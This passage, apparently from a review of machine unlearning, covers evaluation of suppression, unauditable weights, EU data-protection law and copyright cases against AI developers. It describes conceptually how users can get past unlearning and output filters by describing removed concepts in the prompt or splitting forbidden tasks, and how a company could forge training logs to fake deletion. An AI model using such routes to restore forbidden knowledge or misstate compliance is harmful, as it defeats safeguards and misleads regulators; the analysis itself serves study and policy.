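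EL10 can therefore expose poor suppression, but a low value is weaker evidence about the inside of the model. EL10 is calculated from output probabilities, and the training directly lowers the probability of the person's name, parts of which EL10 can also count. Mahmood and colleagues also measured activations, which moved 5.9 times as far for questions about the person as for harmless questions. But RMU also changes activations sharply on its target subject, and the knowledge survived there. Mahmood and colleagues did not run a relearning test, which would be the obvious next step.

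### Why the weights cannot prove compliance

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting a model's weights cannot prove to a regulator that a company has unlearned Tarn's record, because different data can produce the same weights.

Each step of ordinary training uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples. In a model with one weight, if Tarn's record has a gradient of 3 and another record has a gradient of 1, the average is 2. Two unrelated records with gradients of 2 each would change the weight by the same amount. Without changing the model, a company could replace every batch in its training log that contains Tarn's record with a matching one that doesn't, then claim that its existing weights never depended on Tarn. Thudi and colleagues showed that such forgeries are possible with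 standard models and datasets, up to a small error at each step.

They compare this to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder hands over an identical brick from someone else and leaves the castle as it is. The castle looks the same whoever owns the bricks in it, so only a record of how it was built could show whether the friend's brick is still there, and the builder could forge that record.

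Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure. A company can claim only that it followed a suitable procedure, and it needs outside auditors to confirm this. Retraining the model without the record to be deleted is one such procedure. A version that takes less computation divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. Shankar and colleagues think even this takes too much computation for large language models.

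The forgery argument is strong in disputes over whether a company used someone's data, but weaker on whether the model still contains that data. If a tester recovers 14 March 1957 without supplying it, the date is in the weights, whatever the training log shows. The strict definition of unlearning also still partly holds, because it compares two procedures rather than two finished models.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes another way to make unlearning auditable. It uses a statistical test of independence instead of a comparison to a retrained model, which an auditor usually doesn't have. It proves that a model achieves approximate unlearning if it passes this test and stays useful. But the test applies to outputs, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement over whether outputs are the right thing to test.

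### Removing data does not prevent the output

Even perfect removal may not stop a model from using the forbidden knowledge. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give an example in *UnUnlearning*. Suppose a model knows that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can describe a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about it again.

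If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $x$ a request about the forgotten subject, the user looks for added text $c$ such that

$$\hat M(c, x) \approx M(x)$$

A retrained model has the same weakness, so a better edit could not fix it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need filters to catch attempts to put the knowledge back. They doubt that filters are enough, since a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, and an attacker may learn from a refusal which information is dangerous.

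Their paper is a conceptual argument without measurements, and it deliberately leaves out privacy, where nobody can put a fact such as Tarn's date of birth back through the prompt without already knowing it. The argument is strongest for subjects that a user can explain in general terms and the model can then work out in detail. Removal still helps against someone who knows too little to write the explanation. When the weights are public, the recommended filter is not available, and the developer can only hope that few people can supply the missing knowledge.

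Bogen and colleagues describe a similar gap that arises even when nobody tries to reintroduce the knowledge. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very close to Mickey Mouse because its training data include people's own photographs of the character. To prevent this by removing data, the developer would have to decide how much to remove. Removing only official pictures would leave the photographs, while removing everything related to cartoon mice would also remove much that nobody objected to.

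The same problem arises with private facts. Suppose a company deletes all of a patient's records and retrains its model, and a user then enters the patient's age and address. The model may still infer the patient's illness from what it learned about similar people. Retraining resolves the complaint that the company used the records without consent, which a filter would not have done. But if the patient wants nobody to learn about the illness, the company still needs a filter.

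### Erasure under European data protection law

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased on several grounds, for example when a company no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The right has exceptions, including some for the public interest. The article does not mention model weights.

The European Data Protection Board brings together the national authorities that enforce the regulation. Its opinion on AI models, EDPB (2024), states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though the weights are only numbers, so authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the risk that someone extracts personal data directly from it and the risk that someone obtains them by asking it questions are both insignificant. The authority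 must consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use, and also the possibility that the model itself is leaked.

Filtering a model's answers reduces only the risk that someone will extract personal data by asking questions. The EDPB notes that measures on outputs may have no effect on extraction by someone with direct access to the model. A company therefore can't make a model anonymous just by blocking answers, although an authority may demand less of a model that only employees can reach than of one that anyone can download. Passing a test against known attacks also doesn't show that a model will resist other attacks.

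A model that is not anonymous can still be lawful, but its operator has to comply with the GDPR. Companies often rely on a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people concerned. The EDPB lists output filters and unlearning among the measures that can count in a company's favour in that assessment, if they go beyond what the law already requires. It does not treat either as a general substitute for erasure.

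If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is not possible, the authority can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may order less if the company retrains the model. *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that unlawful training need not affect later use if the company can show that the model has become anonymous. Successful removal would therefore have a legal benefit that a filter lacks.

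Suppression also has a legal precedent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice decided that Google had to hide certain results from searches for a person's name in the EU, but not worldwide. Bogen and colleagues see this as the closest parallel to output suppression, because the court did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. The parallel is imperfect, since the case was about where the duty to hide results applied, not about a company that had trained a model on the data.

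Two complaints about ChatGPT raise the question more directly. In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. ChatGPT had since stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model and that hiding them from users was not enough. Both complaints rely mainly on the duty to keep personal data accurate. Only an authority or a court can confirm noyb's reading of the law.

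### Copyright in the weights and in the answers

In copyright cases, a filter matters most if the infringement lies in the answer. Bogen and colleagues explain that US courts have often accepted intermediate copies made to produce something new as fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts are less likely to accept an answer that is substantially similar to the original. But courts judge substantial similarity case by case, and no program can reliably detect it. A filter that blocks every picture resembling Spiderman also blocks lawful parodies.

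GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that the model's weights can infringe copyright, because lyrics memorised in them are copies separate from those in the answers. On this reasoning, a filter stops the infringement in the answers but not in the weights, so the suppression that Shankar and colleagues consider sufficient for copyrighted text would not be enough. However, the court inferred the memorisation from the answers, so it would have been much harder to prove if a filter had blocked all the lyrics. The judgment was not final when the court announced it, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

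In the United States, filters have helped defendants. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use. The judge noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to stop infringing answers, and that the authors suing the company did not claim any had reached users. The judge said it would have been a different case if any had. In September 2025, the parties agreed to settle the remaining dispute, over pirated copies of books, for $1.5 billion.

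Music publishers had also sued Anthropic, in *Concord v. Anthropic*, because Claude reproduced lyrics. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement that Anthropic would keep its existing guards against this and apply them to new models. The agreement covered only the models' answers and left open whether Anthropic had been allowed to train on the lyrics. If a court decided that a model's weights were an infringing copy, it could order them destroyed under US law. Unlearning might then look like a milder alternative, but Bogen and colleagues warn that judges would have to consider how poorly it works and what else it might damage.
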